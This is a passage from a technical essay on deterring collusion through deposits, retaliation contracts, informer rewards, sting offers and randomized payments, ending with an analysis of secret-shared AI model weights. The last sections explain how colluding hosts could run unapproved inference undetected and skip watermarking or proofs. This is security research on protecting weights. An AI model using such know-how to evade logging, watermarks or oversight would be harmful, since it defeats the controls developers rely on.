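Anonymous reporting does not help, because the program punishes everyone no matter who reported. Identifying the colluders does not help either, because the proof already lets the client fine all of them. Bormet and colleagues designed their secret-sharing scheme so that colluders leave evidence even when a trusted program helps them, but Kelkar and colleagues object that the scheme covers only one form of retaliation, so the evidence may still go unused.

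A smart contract acts only when somebody sends it a message, and no member would want to trigger a contract that destroys its own deposit. The colluders can solve this by offering a small payment to any outsider who tells the contract about a report. If some members hold no proof, the contract can instead give them the forfeited deposits, so they will want to trigger it. If all members hold proof, it can reward a member that triggers it alone and destroy everything if two do.

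The theorem shows that silence is an equilibrium, but members can still fear that somebody will report. In the two-host example with *V* = 100, a member whose partner reports ends at 100 − 120 − 120 = −140, so colluding is worthwhile only if the chance of a report is below 100 / 240, or about 42%. With a thousand hosts, each member must deposit 119,880 with the other colluders and would end at −119,900 after a report. The chance that at least one of the other 999 reports must then be below one in 1,200, or about one in 1.2 million for each. A single host acting out of spite, or a thief who steals its proof, could make all the others lose their deposits.

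Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, observes that Kelkar and colleagues model only rational parties, whereas the designs of Gong and colleagues also allow for malicious parties and for coalitions whose members trust and never harm one another. A client can at best limit the size of such a coalition, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. Gong describes a retaliation contract as a weaker bond than such trust, so the client has more room to protect ordinary secrets.

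### The one-whistle mechanism

Since no deposit protects against every retaliation contract, Kelkar and colleagues look for rules that force the colluders to deposit much more than honest hosts do. In their one-whistle mechanism, each host deposits slightly more than *V* + γ, where γ is a safety margin that the client chooses. If exactly one report arrives, the informer receives all the deposits, including its own. If two or more arrive, the program takes every deposit and pays nobody.

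Hosts have to decide whether to report without seeing what the others do. The program therefore accepts sealed messages that nobody can open until the reporting period ends, and hosts can send sealed messages containing no proof as decoys.

The mechanism withstands any retaliation contract with deposits of up to (*n* − 1) × γ. Suppose there are two hosts, *V* = 100 and γ = 20. Each host deposits 120 with the client, plus a tiny amount to break ties. The limit is (2 − 1) × 20 = 20, and the colluders deposit exactly that amount with each other.

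- If both stay silent, each has 100. A host that reports alone collects 240 and loses its two deposits, 120 and 20, which leaves it with 200. Silence is therefore not stable.
- If one reports, the other has gained 100 and lost 120. The retaliation contract can give it at most the informer's 20, which brings it almost back to zero. The tiny extra amount in the client's deposit keeps it just below.
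- If both report, each has gained 100 and lost 120, and moving money between them cannot save both.

In every case, at least one host would do worse by colluding than by staying honest, so it refuses to collude. The next table uses the same amounts for larger groups.

| Hosts that must all collude | Each host's deposit with the client | Reward for a lone informer | Largest retaliation deposit it withstands | Retaliation deposit that keeps all silent |
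|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 240 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 40 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 120,000 | 19,980 | 119,880 |

In an example from Kelkar and colleagues, a thousand hosts each deposit an extra $1,000, which protects the client against retaliation deposits of up to about a million dollars. With two hosts, the colluders need to add only one dollar to their deposit for each extra dollar in the client's.

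If any *t* of the *n* hosts can recover the secret, the limit is (*t* − 1) × γ. A client that spreads a secret over a thousand hosts but lets any two recover it gets protection of 20, the same as if it used only two hosts. To get more protection, it has to raise *t*.

Kelkar and colleagues also prove that no other rules with the same deposit do better when only one colluder holds proof. That member deposits (*n* − 1) × γ in a contract with the others, which pays γ to each of them if any report appears. If reporting would bring the member less than the (*n* − 1) × γ it would lose, it stays silent. If reporting would bring more, the member reports, but the payments cover the others' losses from colluding, so the collusion still succeeds.

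### Reports that the colluders stage together

Two hosts could plan such a report from the start. The ringleader recovers the secret, reports the collusion, collects 240 and passes 120 to the follower. Each host has then lost 120 and received 120, so each keeps its gain of 100.

The client's program never pays out more than it takes in, so a coalition of all the hosts cannot profit from the program itself by staging a report. But if all the fines go to the informer, the coalition loses nothing either. The ringleader would need to deposit 120 with the follower to guarantee an even split, since the ringleader could otherwise keep the whole reward.

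The colluders can avoid even that deposit if their program sends the report itself, from an account they own jointly. The program then collects the 240 and gives each host 120. A host that added its own report would cancel the reward and end at −20. To block this, Kelkar and colleagues suggest that the client either refuse reports from accounts that a program controls or require cryptographic proof that a single party owns the account.

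They also offer a version that is safe without such checks. Each host deposits *n* / (*n* − 1) × *V* + γ, which is 220 for two hosts, 170 for three and about 120 for a thousand. With two hosts, a lone informer receives 240 of the 440 deposited. The program keeps the other 200, which is everything the two hosts gained from the secret, so a staged report leaves them with no net gain.

The client could take the 200 as compensation instead of destroying it. Kelkar and colleagues do something like this for a firm that looks after customers' cryptocurrency and splits each wallet's key among a committee. If somebody proves that the committee recovered the key, the program repays the customer the wallet's value, then pays the informer.

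A lower threshold puts honest hosts' deposits at risk. Suppose any two of three hosts can recover the secret, and each has deposited 120. If a lone informer received all 360, two colluders could stage a report and take 120 from the third host. In the wallet design, the informer therefore receives about as many deposits as there are colluders, here 240. The honest host still loses its 120 if the proof does not show who colluded.

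All these deposits depend on *V*, which the client has to know or guess. For a wallet, *V* is the balance divided by the number of colluders. If nobody can observe a secret's value, Kelkar and colleagues would let the client name a sum to insure and pay a premium for it. The client and the hosts cannot profit together by exaggerating the sum, because any compensation comes out of the hosts' deposits. The premium discourages clients from making hosts lock up money needlessly. Kelkar and colleagues suspect that no good rules exist for secrets whose value can jump.

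### Burning money whenever the client disputes

A much smaller punishment can be enough to deter an informer when the contract pays only slightly more for informing than the follower would earn by staying silent. For example, under Dong and colleagues' Traitor's contract, the follower keeps its promises to the ringleader but secretly reports the deal. In the running example, where each host has deposited 320 with the client and the bribe is 30, a loyal follower earns 130 and an informer earns 140.

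Every report leads the client to raise a dispute, which appears on the blockchain. Suppose the two hosts add a clause to the Colluder's contract that requires each to pay in another 20, and the program destroys both payments if the client raises a dispute over the job. If both hosts stay loyal, they send matching answers, so no dispute arises and neither loses anything. An informer now earns 140 − 20 = 120, which is less than the 130 for staying silent.

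Informing pays only 10 more than staying silent, so any burn above 10 keeps the informer silent. The general theorem guarantees silence only at a retaliation deposit of 320. Much less is enough here because most of the ringleader's lost deposit pays for the recomputation, and the informer also has to do the work.

The ringleader must also prefer to send the agreed wrong answer even if it expects a report. The colluders can ensure this by raising their ordinary deposits from 410 to 440. The right answer then leaves the ringleader at −380 whether or not the follower reports, while the wrong answer earns it 70 if the follower stays silent and leaves it at −370 if the follower reports. The follower can work this out, so it expects the wrong answer and stays silent. The ringleader earns 70 instead of the 40 from honest work, so proposing collusion is profitable again.

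The clause also removes the ringleader's incentive to propose collusion as a trap. Without it, a ringleader that proposed the deal and then reported it first would earn 80, more than the 70 from a loyal partnership. With a burn of 20, the trap earns it only 60.

The contracts of Dong and colleagues do not rule out a clause that punishes the informer. In their work on watchtowers, Sheng and colleagues note that a report detectably lowers the other colluders' payoffs, and that colluders might use this change to strengthen their deposits.

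### Larger rewards and random disputes

The client can widen the informer's margin, but the colluders can cancel it with a larger burn. Raising deposits from 320 to 420 makes the margin 110, so the colluders need a burn of just over 110. The client could also add its own money to the reward, but above about 290, two hosts would earn more by staging a betrayal than by working honestly. With the original deposits, this limit caps the margin at about 300, which a burn of 300 cancels.

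Another response is to raise disputes at random, even when the answers match, so that a dispute no longer proves that somebody reported. Suppose the client does this for 5% of jobs. A random dispute exposes the wrong answer, and a loyal follower that would have earned 130 ends at −290, less the burn. If the burn is *x*, the follower expects

130 − 0.05 × (420 + *x*)

from silence and 140 − *x* from reporting. Silence is better once *x* exceeds about 33, so the colluders have to burn three times as much as before. With a bribe of 30, the ringleader still expects about 47 from colluding, which is more than the 40 from honest work.

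More frequent checks stop the collusion, but the client then relies on the checks rather than on an informer. Two hosts that cheat without a bribe each earn 100 if the client does not check and lose 320 if it does. If the client checks one job in seven, each host expects 100 − 420 / 7 = 40, the same as from honest work. The checks cost the client about 36 per job on top of the 200 it pays the hosts, because it must pay for each recomputation that finds no fault.

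Random disputes don't help a client whose hosts have pooled shares of a secret, because redoing a correct calculation doesn't reveal the collusion. In this case, only a report with proof leads to fines, so the colluders' program can infer from the fines that someone has reported.

### Hiding the informer

To protect the informer from retaliation, *Breaking the Secret* has it report anonymously and send its money through a service that mixes many users' payments. The informer also loses its honesty deposit along with the other colluders, so its finances look like theirs from outside. The reward later covers this loss.

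Hiding the informer's identity works against colluders who would take only the traitor's deposit, but the retaliation contract of Kelkar and colleagues destroys every member's deposit if anyone reports. If five robots each have an honesty deposit of 1,000, the informer collects 4,000 from the others. If each robot has also put more than 4,000 into the retaliation contract, reporting loses money, however well the system hides the informer.

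In Kelkar and colleagues' model, colluders gain little from being able to identify the informer. They can replace any contract that fines the informer by name with one that requires the same deposits and fines everyone whenever the number of reports differs from the agreed number. In equilibrium everyone follows the plan, so no one pays the extra fines.

Anonymity matters more for punishments outside the contract, such as losing customers or partners. But it protects an informer only if many others could have sent the report. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed cases published by a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them, only a few people knew the information, and sometimes only one did, so technology for hiding the source would hardly have helped. The paper also describes a secret blacklist in the British construction industry that named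 more than 3,000 people, including whistleblowers. Over 40 firms paid £3,000 a year each to consult it.

The colluders' program can hold their deposits until the client has refunded the separate deposits they made with the client. Since a refund is good evidence that nobody reported, a client that wants to conceal a report would have to refund the colluders and give up the fines that pay for the reward. It could pay the informer privately out of its own money and quietly stop hiring the other host, but the informer would have to trust the client to pay.

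### Waiting until the colluders get their money back

A retaliation contract deters its members from reporting only while it holds their deposits. If it refunds those deposits after a year, a member can report the collusion the next day, as long as the client still holds the hosts' deposits and still pays rewards.

Kelkar and colleagues use this to protect services that keep a public log of every request, such as a group of servers that signs documents. A customer might pay the servers to sign something without logging it, and the unlogged signature would be the customer's proof of collusion. The servers are permanently in business and can leave their deposits with the program indefinitely. To silence the customer, they would have to hold its deposit indefinitely too, and few customers would agree to that. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that, if reports are anonymous, a deposit slightly above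 *V* is enough to deter the collusion, whatever retaliation contract the servers offer.

The argument assumes that locking money away forever is a heavy cost. A retaliation contract could pay the customer interest on its deposit, so the customer would lose only the freedom to spend the deposit. Unlike a passing customer, two colluding hosts also expect to stay in business and can leave their deposits in place for as long as the client's contract runs.

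The cost of locked capital depends on the size of the group. Suppose money could earn 5% a year elsewhere. In the one-whistle example with two hosts, each colluder needs a retaliation deposit of just over 20, which costs about 1 a year against a gain of 100. An honest host's deposit of 120 costs 6 a year.

With a thousand hosts, the deposit is just over 19,980, which costs about 1,000 a year. If each colluder holds proof and has to make this deposit, the cost exceeds its gain of 100 after about five weeks. But if the colluders arrange for only one member to hold the proof, only that member needs a deposit, and the group can split the cost at about 1 a year each. A client that relies on the cost of capital therefore needs a scheme that gives proof to many colluders. The scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues doesn't ensure this, because colluders can let one host do the search, and only that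 host can then inform.

Kelkar and colleagues argue that borrowing the deposit would not make retaliation cheaper. A lender offered too little security would bear the risk of the borrower losing the money, so it would either refuse the loan or charge for the risk.

### Putting a crime in writing

A criminal smart contract is a program that enforces an illegal deal. Like any written agreement, it can become evidence against the people who signed it.

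*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) examines price-fixing cartels from a legal perspective. In one example, four companies each pay ten tokens into a smart contract, which redistributes them according to how well each company keeps to the agreement. Schrepel expects such contracts to make cartels more stable and reduce leniency applications. Members appear on a public blockchain only under pseudonyms, so an authority may need to raid their offices to connect an account to a company. On a private blockchain, which only chosen users can read, the ringleader can keep most of the records from the other members, so a member that wants leniency may have too little evidence to offer. The members can also agree to delete everything when they leave.

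These protections have gaps. Records on a public blockchain are hard to delete, and specialist firms help the police trace payments on it. On a private blockchain, the founder usually knows who the members are, and any member may have kept a copy of the data. Schrepel regards such a copy as the main remaining danger to colluders who have deleted their records.

A copy also remains useful after the retaliation contract has refunded the deposits, so a member can hand it to prosecutors once the contract can no longer punish the member. A 2% chance of a 5,000 penalty is enough to cancel a gain of 100. Large cloud companies, which have auditors and own assets that a court can seize, would take this risk more seriously than an anonymous operator in a country that does not cooperate with investigators. The informer runs the same risk, because it also signed the contract and paid a deposit.

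## Testing hosts with fake bribes

A client can test a host by sending it a fake collusion proposal, called a sting offer, or by paying somebody else to send one. If hosts cannot tell fake proposals from real ones, accepting a real one becomes riskier, which encourages hosts to report the first proposal they receive. Reporting it is also safer than joining the collusion to expose it, because a host that joins can lose its deposit to the other colluders and may have to answer to prosecutors.

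The contracts of Dong, Dziembowski, Kelkar and their colleagues do not use fake bribes. Published schemes for cloud computing or secret sharing that use them are hard to find, if any exist. The closest models come from the economics of corruption and from governments that test their own officials.

### Running a test

The client can write to a host under a false name, hire a firm to do it, or pay one host to approach another. The message has to include what a real ringleader would offer, such as a price, a way of paying and some sign that the sender can deliver. A client that dealt the shares of a secret knows all of them, so it can attach a genuine share.

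A host passes if it reports the offer within a set time. Refusing quietly is not enough, because a real ringleader could then try the next host. Moldova tests its officials with fake bribes and treats silence as a lesser failure. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), a failed test stays on an official's record for five years if the official broke the anti-corruption rules and one year if they only failed to report.

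A host can pass a test by reporting the bribe without proof, because the client can check the report against its own list of tests. This avoids a problem with pooled shares, where evidence appears only after somebody has recovered the secret. After reporting, the host can still play along with the bribe to collect evidence.

A host that accepts a fake bribe loses some or all of its deposit, and the client may also dismiss the host. The contract should count an acceptance only if the host has signed it, because a dishonest client could otherwise invent one and take the deposit.

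### How many tests a client needs

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the offers a host receives are fake. Accepting a real offer brings a gain *G*, and accepting a fake one costs a penalty *P*. By the same arithmetic as for a ringleader's proposal, accepting pays only if

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If a host gains *G* = 1,000 by accepting a real bribe and loses *P* = 4,000 by accepting a fake one, accepting is profitable on average only when the share of fake offers is below 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. A host that accepts expects to gain 900 − 400 = 500 if one offer in ten is fake, and to lose 500 if three in ten are. A reward of 100 for reporting an offer lowers that limit to 900 / 5,000 = 0.18, because accepting must then earn more than the reward.

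The limit is a share of all offers, so the rarer real offers are, the fewer tests the client needs. Rearranging the inequality shows that the client needs more than *G* / *P* tests for each real offer, which here means more than one test for every four real offers. If a host receives a real offer once a year, the client has to test it slightly more than once every four years, and if a real offer comes once in ten years, slightly more than once every 40 years. Successful tests also deter ringleaders, which makes the next offer more likely to be fake.

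In practice the client has to test often enough to be credible, because no host would believe in a test that comes once in 40 years. It can also announce how many tests it runs. The client needs more tests when the secret is worth more to the host. If the secret is worth 100,000, the limit rises to 0.96, and the client needs 25 tests for every real offer of that size, or two and a half a year if a real offer comes every ten years.

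Offers that lead to a lasting partnership are harder to deter. Researchers who submit papers to large computing conferences often review for them too, and some now look on public platforms for strangers who will trade high scores. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models this trade. Whoever reveals their paper's number first gives evidence to the other person, who may be collecting it to report them. If *L* is the loss from a report and *W* is the value of a genuine partnership, a researcher should reveal the number first only if the share of genuine partners is at least *L* / (*W* + *L*). This is equivalent to the earlier limit on the share of fake partners.

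*W* includes the value of every future exchange. If each round brings 1,000 but is valued at 80% of the one before, a lasting partnership is worth 5,000. With a penalty of 4,000, the share of offers that must be fake rises from 20% to about 56%, so the client needs five tests for every four real offers instead of one.

Xing and Brian also simulated 20,000 reviewers who differed in patience and in how much they valued a good review. According to the formula, about 57% of partners must be genuine for collusion to take hold, but in the simulation the threshold was about 63%. It was higher because colluders also compete with one another and become easier to detect as their numbers grow. The simulation used assumed values for much of what conferences keep secret, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the percentages. Xing and Brian note that a conference could lower the share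 of genuine partners by running stings on its own reviewers, but they do not recommend doing so.

### What a tester cannot copy

The limit applies to each kind of offer separately. If a real ringleader can do something that no tester ever does, a host that sees it will know the offer is real, so *q* is zero for that kind of offer.

A follower might first ask for a genuine share. In the straight-line example, the secret is 5, host 1 holds the share 8 and host 2 holds 11. If the client tests host 2 by sending it the true 8, host 2 can work out the secret. If the client sends a made-up 9 instead, host 2 draws the line through 9 and 11 and gets 7, and can't tell from the shares alone that this is wrong. But if the client has published a fingerprint of the secret so that informers can prove they know it, host 2 can calculate the fingerprint of 7. The result is 34 instead of the published 93, so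 host 2 knows that the offer is a test.

The client can avoid this by dealing shares of worthless secrets alongside the real ones and testing hosts only on the worthless ones. All shares look like random numbers, so a host cannot tell from its own share which secrets are real. With a threshold of three, the client could also send a host one genuine share of a real secret, because the host would still be one share short. But the host would then need only one accomplice instead of two, so the client would have to deal new shares afterwards.

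The full scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues makes it harder for the client to fake a bribe, because the client never sees the hosts' pieces and so cannot copy them. A real ringleader can prove that it is genuine by sending its pieces, which the follower can check by solving the puzzle. But the follower then holds evidence against the ringleader, so the ringleader has to trust the follower first.

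A large deposit is also hard for the client to copy in a fake bribe. In the running example of the Colluder's contract, the ringleader locks up 440 and both hosts promise to send the same wrong answer. A careful follower would sign only if the ringleader's account were the one the other host uses in the client's contract, so the client needs that host's help. That host must also send the wrong answer, because if it sent the right one, the Colluder's contract would give the follower the 440. The follower would then earn 120 instead of the 40 from honest work, so it would profit from failing the test.

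If the helper sends the wrong answer, a follower that accepts the offer and stays silent ends at −290, as it would in a real collusion that somebody reports. A follower that reports under the Traitor's contract passes, but the test is expensive. A report normally leaves the client with a net cost of 100, but here the client must also refund the helper's 320 deposit and 30 bribe and pay the helper its usual 100, so the job costs 550 instead of 200. The client could save the 250 for the recomputation by calling off the test as soon as the report arrived, but the informer would then learn that the offer was fake.

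Personal trust is the hardest to imitate. Earlier research on reviewers who trade scores assumed that they were colleagues who already knew each other. A stranger hired by the client cannot pass for an old colleague, so the client can only recruit the colleague. In the Montana paving case, Zito really was talking to the competitor he had approached, but the government was recording the calls. A host that knows its client pays other hosts to make fake offers has some reason to doubt even a familiar partner. Tests are unlikely to create doubt between two hosts that have the same owner or have already colluded successfully.

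### Paying for reports of fake offers

A client that rewards hosts for reporting bribes has to reward reports of its own fake bribes too, or hosts would have little reason to send any reports. The client learns nothing about real colluders from reports of its own tests, and the reward gives hosts a reason to have a friend send them an anonymous offer to report.

The client can solve both problems by sending hosts fake bribes as tests and paying for unproven reports only when they match a test. Suppose the reward is 100 and a host receives one test a year and one real offer every ten years. Ten of every eleven offers are tests, so a host that reports them all earns an average of about 91 per report. An invented offer matches no test, so reporting it earns nothing. Since an unmatched report could also be a real tip, the client can investigate it and pay a larger reward if it finds proof.

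If the client paid immediately for reports of fake bribes, a host that reported an offer and received no payment would learn that the offer was real and could go back to the ringleader. The client should therefore settle all reports together, for example once a year. A steady flow of reports about fake bribes also protects a host that reports a real one, because a ringleader who hears of a report cannot be sure which offer it concerned.

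The list of tests then becomes valuable, because a host that bought it from one of the client's employees could safely accept every bribe that was not on it.

### Building distrust into the payments

A client can also make colluders distrust each other without sending fake offers, by giving only one of them secret information about their payments. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) study a firm and a supervisor who both know a fact that a third party wants them to report truthfully. In their worked example, the firm gains 10 if both report it falsely. The third party chooses one of two payment schedules at random and tells only the supervisor which one it is. If the firm's normal pay is zero, the payoffs, including the gain of 10, are as follows.

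| | Firm, if both are honest | Firm, if both lie | Supervisor, if both are honest | Supervisor, if both lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 11 | −1 | −5.5 | 5.5 |
| Schedule B | −11 | 21 | 5.5 | −5.5 |

Under schedule A, the supervisor gains 11 by lying and would do it without a bribe. Under schedule B, it loses 11 by lying and wants a bribe of more than 11. If the firm offers less than 11, only a supervisor on schedule A accepts, and the lie costs the firm 12 in addition to the bribe. Even if the supervisor paid the firm 11 to go along with the lie, the firm would still lose 1. If the firm offers more than 11, the supervisor always accepts, but the firm gains 32 from the lie half the time and loses 12 the other half. Its average gain is 10, which is less than the bribe. No bribe is worth offering, and honest reports cost the third party nothing on average.

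The name comes from the used-car market, where the sellers most willing to accept a low price are those with bad cars, or "lemons". For the firm, the lemon is a supervisor who is eager to collude. Von Negenborn and Pollrich compare their scheme to mystery shopping, where staff have to treat every customer with care because they know any of them may be an inspector.

The result holds only if the bribe cannot depend on what each party finally receives. If the client paid on a public blockchain, two hosts could get around this with a smart contract that reads the payments and adjusts the bribe. To prevent this, the client would have to pay in private.

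A simpler version keeps only one payment secret. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) study whether an employer should randomise the incentives of a monitor whom an offender can bribe to destroy evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs the offender a fine of 100 and earns the monitor a bonus of 30. A bribe just above 30 then buys silence. Now suppose that half of the monitors get no bonus and the other half get 60, and each monitor alone knows their own bonus. The average is still 30. The offender can offer almost nothing, which succeeds half the time and leaves an expected fine of 50, or offer just over 60, which always succeeds. The offender's lowest expected cost rises from about 30 to about 50, at no extra cost to the employer. Ortner and Chassang find that whether random incentives are best depends on what each side already knows that the other doesn't.

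Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, object that a monitor with a random wage will still sometimes accept a small bribe, so a caught offender always has reason to offer one. They add that the scheme of von Negenborn and Pollrich reaches its negligible cost only with unlimited rewards and punishments. They illustrate their own design with a developer who will make £10 million from a hotel if an auditor hides evidence that it harms wildlife. The regulator could outbid any profitable bribe by promising the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence, but that is expensive. Instead, it gives the auditor and the developer a secret random number each. If the auditor produces the evidence, the one with the higher number wins £10.1 million, but only if the gap is wide enough.

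In the simplest version, each player has a number from 0 to 1 and wins if half of its number is at least as high as the other's. Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A player with a 1 would win half the time, which is worth £5.05 million on average, so it refuses the £5 million. So does any player with a number above about 0.99. A player with 0.99 can foresee this, so it knows that a partner who still wants the deal has a number no higher than its own. It would also win half the time against such a partner, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to zero, so the players never agree to the deal.

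A trusted third party could still make the side deal work by collecting both numbers and letting the auditor report only when someone would win. Stapenhurst and Clausen prevent this by drawing the winning margin at random and keeping it secret until the end. They prove that the colluders then can't profit from any side deal, even one enforced by a third party, and that no cheaper payment scheme achieves this. Their scheme costs about half of what the colluders would gain, or about 1/*n* of it when *n* parties must all agree.

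The proof assumes that the parties cannot prove their numbers to each other, so the regulator also gives them fake cards. It also assumes that they cannot give up their winnings in advance and that nobody can punish them for refusing a bribe. The extra £0.1 million that decides the outcome is small, so parties who meet often may prefer to keep a reputation for accepting deals. The organiser of the game could take bribes too. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest replacing the organiser with a cryptographic protocol, possibly borrowing from voting systems that stop voters from proving how they voted, but they have not built one.

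The hotel design also relies on the report cancelling the permit. Similarly, if two hosts send a client the same wrong answer, a report makes the client recompute it. Hosts that have pooled their shares, however, still know the secret after a report, so random payments could lead them to report the collusion but could not undo the gain.

### Tests of police and officials

Police forces have long used fake opportunities for corruption to test their officers. In one New York test, an undercover officer pretended to be drunk in an illegally parked car, and the officer being tested took $20 from it and later pleaded guilty to a disciplinary charge. Figures on these tests are scarce. NYCLU, a civil liberties group, obtained 16 years of the force's internal corruption reports and found that the later ones stopped giving the annual number of integrity tests. The reports also shrank, from an average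 of more than 50 pages in 1993 and 1994 to 14 pages each in 2007 and 2008. When a force hides how often it tests, its officers also have less reason to expect a test.

Moldova provides better evidence of how tests affect the reporting of real bribe offers. According to Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025), officials there reported almost no offers before the state began sending undercover testers in 2014, and several dozen as soon as it did. Within months, a constitutional court ruling set the programme back, and reports fell to almost nothing again.

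Some of these reports probably concerned the tests themselves, and the number of reports does not show whether bribery became rarer. But judges also reported offers, apparently for the first time, although the law did not allow the state to test them. Their reports must have concerned real offers, even if the judges mistook some for tests. So people who had little to fear from a test had started to report offers, which is what a client wants from its hosts.

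The quick reversal suggests that hosts may stop reporting bribes soon after they stop expecting tests, so a client has to keep testing for as long as the secret matters.

### Entrapment and consent

A tester can push someone into committing the offence the test is meant to detect. In the European case, an undercover tester in Moldova cut down a tree in 2019 and, when the head of the local environmental inspectorate arrived, offered him various items to overlook it. The inspector refused and fined him. When the tester came back with proof of payment, the inspector told him that the law required confiscating his chainsaw. By the government's account, the tester asked whether the inspector needed it, and the inspector said yes and showed him a car to leave it in. The inspector lost his job. He argued that the tester had tempted him with brandy, fish and money before the chainsaw, but the Moldovan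 courts never addressed this argument.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled that testing an official's integrity is not in itself entrapment, but that the official in this case had not had a fair hearing. Verfassungsblog draws four conditions from the judgment: a failed test may lead only to disciplinary penalties, there must be an identified risk of corruption, a judge must approve and supervise the test, and the official must be able to challenge the tester in court. It also argues that a tester may repeat an offer that the official has not firmly refused and reported, but should not use emotional blackmail or excessive sums. In an earlier case, the offer was about twice the market price.

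These rules bind states. Private companies can agree to tests in advance, and Moldovan law could serve as a model. Public bodies there must tell their officials that they may face tests, and the officials must countersign the notice. One official who failed a test got his job back because nobody had told him he might be tested. German law is more permissive about testing businesses. Authorities can make test purchases under a false identity without a judge's approval, because they are checking a firm's compliance and not one person's conduct. A client that tests its hosts is doing something similar.

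The contract should therefore state that the client will send fake offers, limit the penalty to the host's deposit and the loss of the job, and let the host dispute a result before an independent arbitrator. Confiscated deposits should not go to the client, which would otherwise profit from setting traps. Before each test, the client should also post a sealed description of it on the blockchain. A host that made a real proposal then could not claim that it was working for the client, and the client could not disown a test to avoid paying a reward. A host needs written permission before helping with a test, because proposing collusion to a competitor can itself be a crime.

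The size of the fake bribes is harder to settle. A ban on excessive sums protects honest hosts from unrealistic temptation, but if no test ever exceeds 1,000, a host offered 100,000 knows the bribe is real. Tests therefore have to be as large as the bribes a thief would offer. Kelkar and colleagues would let a client name the sum for which it insures a secret, and the contract could use that sum as the upper limit for a fake bribe.

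## What this means for hosts of model weights

An AI developer that rents another firm's computers usually has to load its model's weights onto those computers, where the firm could copy them. With secret sharing, the developer could instead split the weights between two or three hosts, which would answer each prompt together using secure multi-party computation (MPC), so that no host ever holds all the weights. This protects the weights only while the hosts do not collude, and a counter-collusion contract would have to deter them from trying.

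### How far shared inference has got

MPC handles a model's large matrix multiplications fairly well, but the small steps between them, which take an ordinary computer little time, need many rounds of messages. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) report that one pass of 64 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 170 seconds under a standard MPC system and less than a second without it. Their own protocols are nearly twice as fast as the standard system.

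Private inference is mostly impractical for larger models. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems and found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, while commercial models exceed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token, after a setup that transfers terabytes of data. Even BERT-large, which has only about 340 million parameters, takes 3 seconds to process 128 tokens in one pass through the two-server system of Ma and colleagues, and each pass uses 2.4 GB of traffic and 37 GB of single-use key material.

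No public service seems to run a large model on secret-shared weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight cryptographic protocols for private inference in *From Models to Services*. Researchers had demonstrated only two of them on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and none on a commercial service. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) states that the assumption of non-colluding parties is hard to satisfy in many practical settings.

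The fast systems of 2026 either leave the model weights public or rely on trusted hardware. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that runs a 70-billion-parameter model on two non-colluding servers with no extra work for either, but it hides only the prompts. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system, MOSAIC, that hides the model from untrusted chips but needs a trusted chip beside them, which takes 43 milliseconds per token. A developer can also put the whole model on one host's confidential-computing chips, which keep data hidden from the machine's owner and slow most queries by less than 7%, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues. A contract between hosts of shared weights would therefore apply to a service that does not yet exist.

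### An unapproved run looks like an approved one

Colluding hosts can run their usual protocol on a prompt that nobody has paid for, without recovering the weights. Each host sees only what it sees in normal operation. This is the MPC attack that Dziembowski and colleagues describe for stored secrets, except that the hosts of a model already have the software installed.

For now the attack is too slow to be very useful. The first system tested on a 7-billion-parameter model needed about five minutes per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. Thieves would do better to pool their shares and run the model at full speed. But any advance that makes approved use practical will also make unapproved use practical, so this problem will grow as the technology improves.

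If the hosts sell unapproved runs, the buyer might inform on them. In the publicly logged services of Kelkar and colleagues, an unlogged signature is proof because anyone can check that only the hosts' key could have made it. A model's answer is ordinary text that the buyer could have typed, so it does not by itself prove that an unapproved run took place.

Hosts could attach a proof to each answer, but colluders would leave it off or supply one that convinces only the buyer. Kelkar and colleagues show that customers cannot expose a service whose results need a separate proof. According to Merbaum and colleagues, Anthropic's FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token from a 400-billion-parameter model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report published by FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Faster proofs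 would help honest hosts show that they ran the right model, but dishonest hosts would still not produce them.

A watermark is harder to detach because it lies in the choice of words. In one scheme, the previous token determines which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and 130 or more would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts. But colluders who compute the answer jointly can skip the step that favours green tokens. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite an attack in which ordinary queries reveal enough to imitate a watermark, which an impostor could use to accuse honest hosts.

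If log entries reveal nothing about the requests behind them, nobody can prove that a host served a request without logging it, because the same proof would work if the request were in the log. Kelkar and colleagues prove this and suggest logging a one-way fingerprint of each request, which works best when requests are hard to guess.

A customer who buys unlogged answers from colluding hosts would have proof of the collusion if the answers were useless without the hosts' signature. For example, a factory's control system might carry out a model's instructions only if the hosts have signed them with a shared key. Anyone who bought unlogged instructions would need the signature too, and could use it to report the hosts. This doesn't work for code or break-in plans, which are useful without a signature.

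### Locked weights cannot answer prompts

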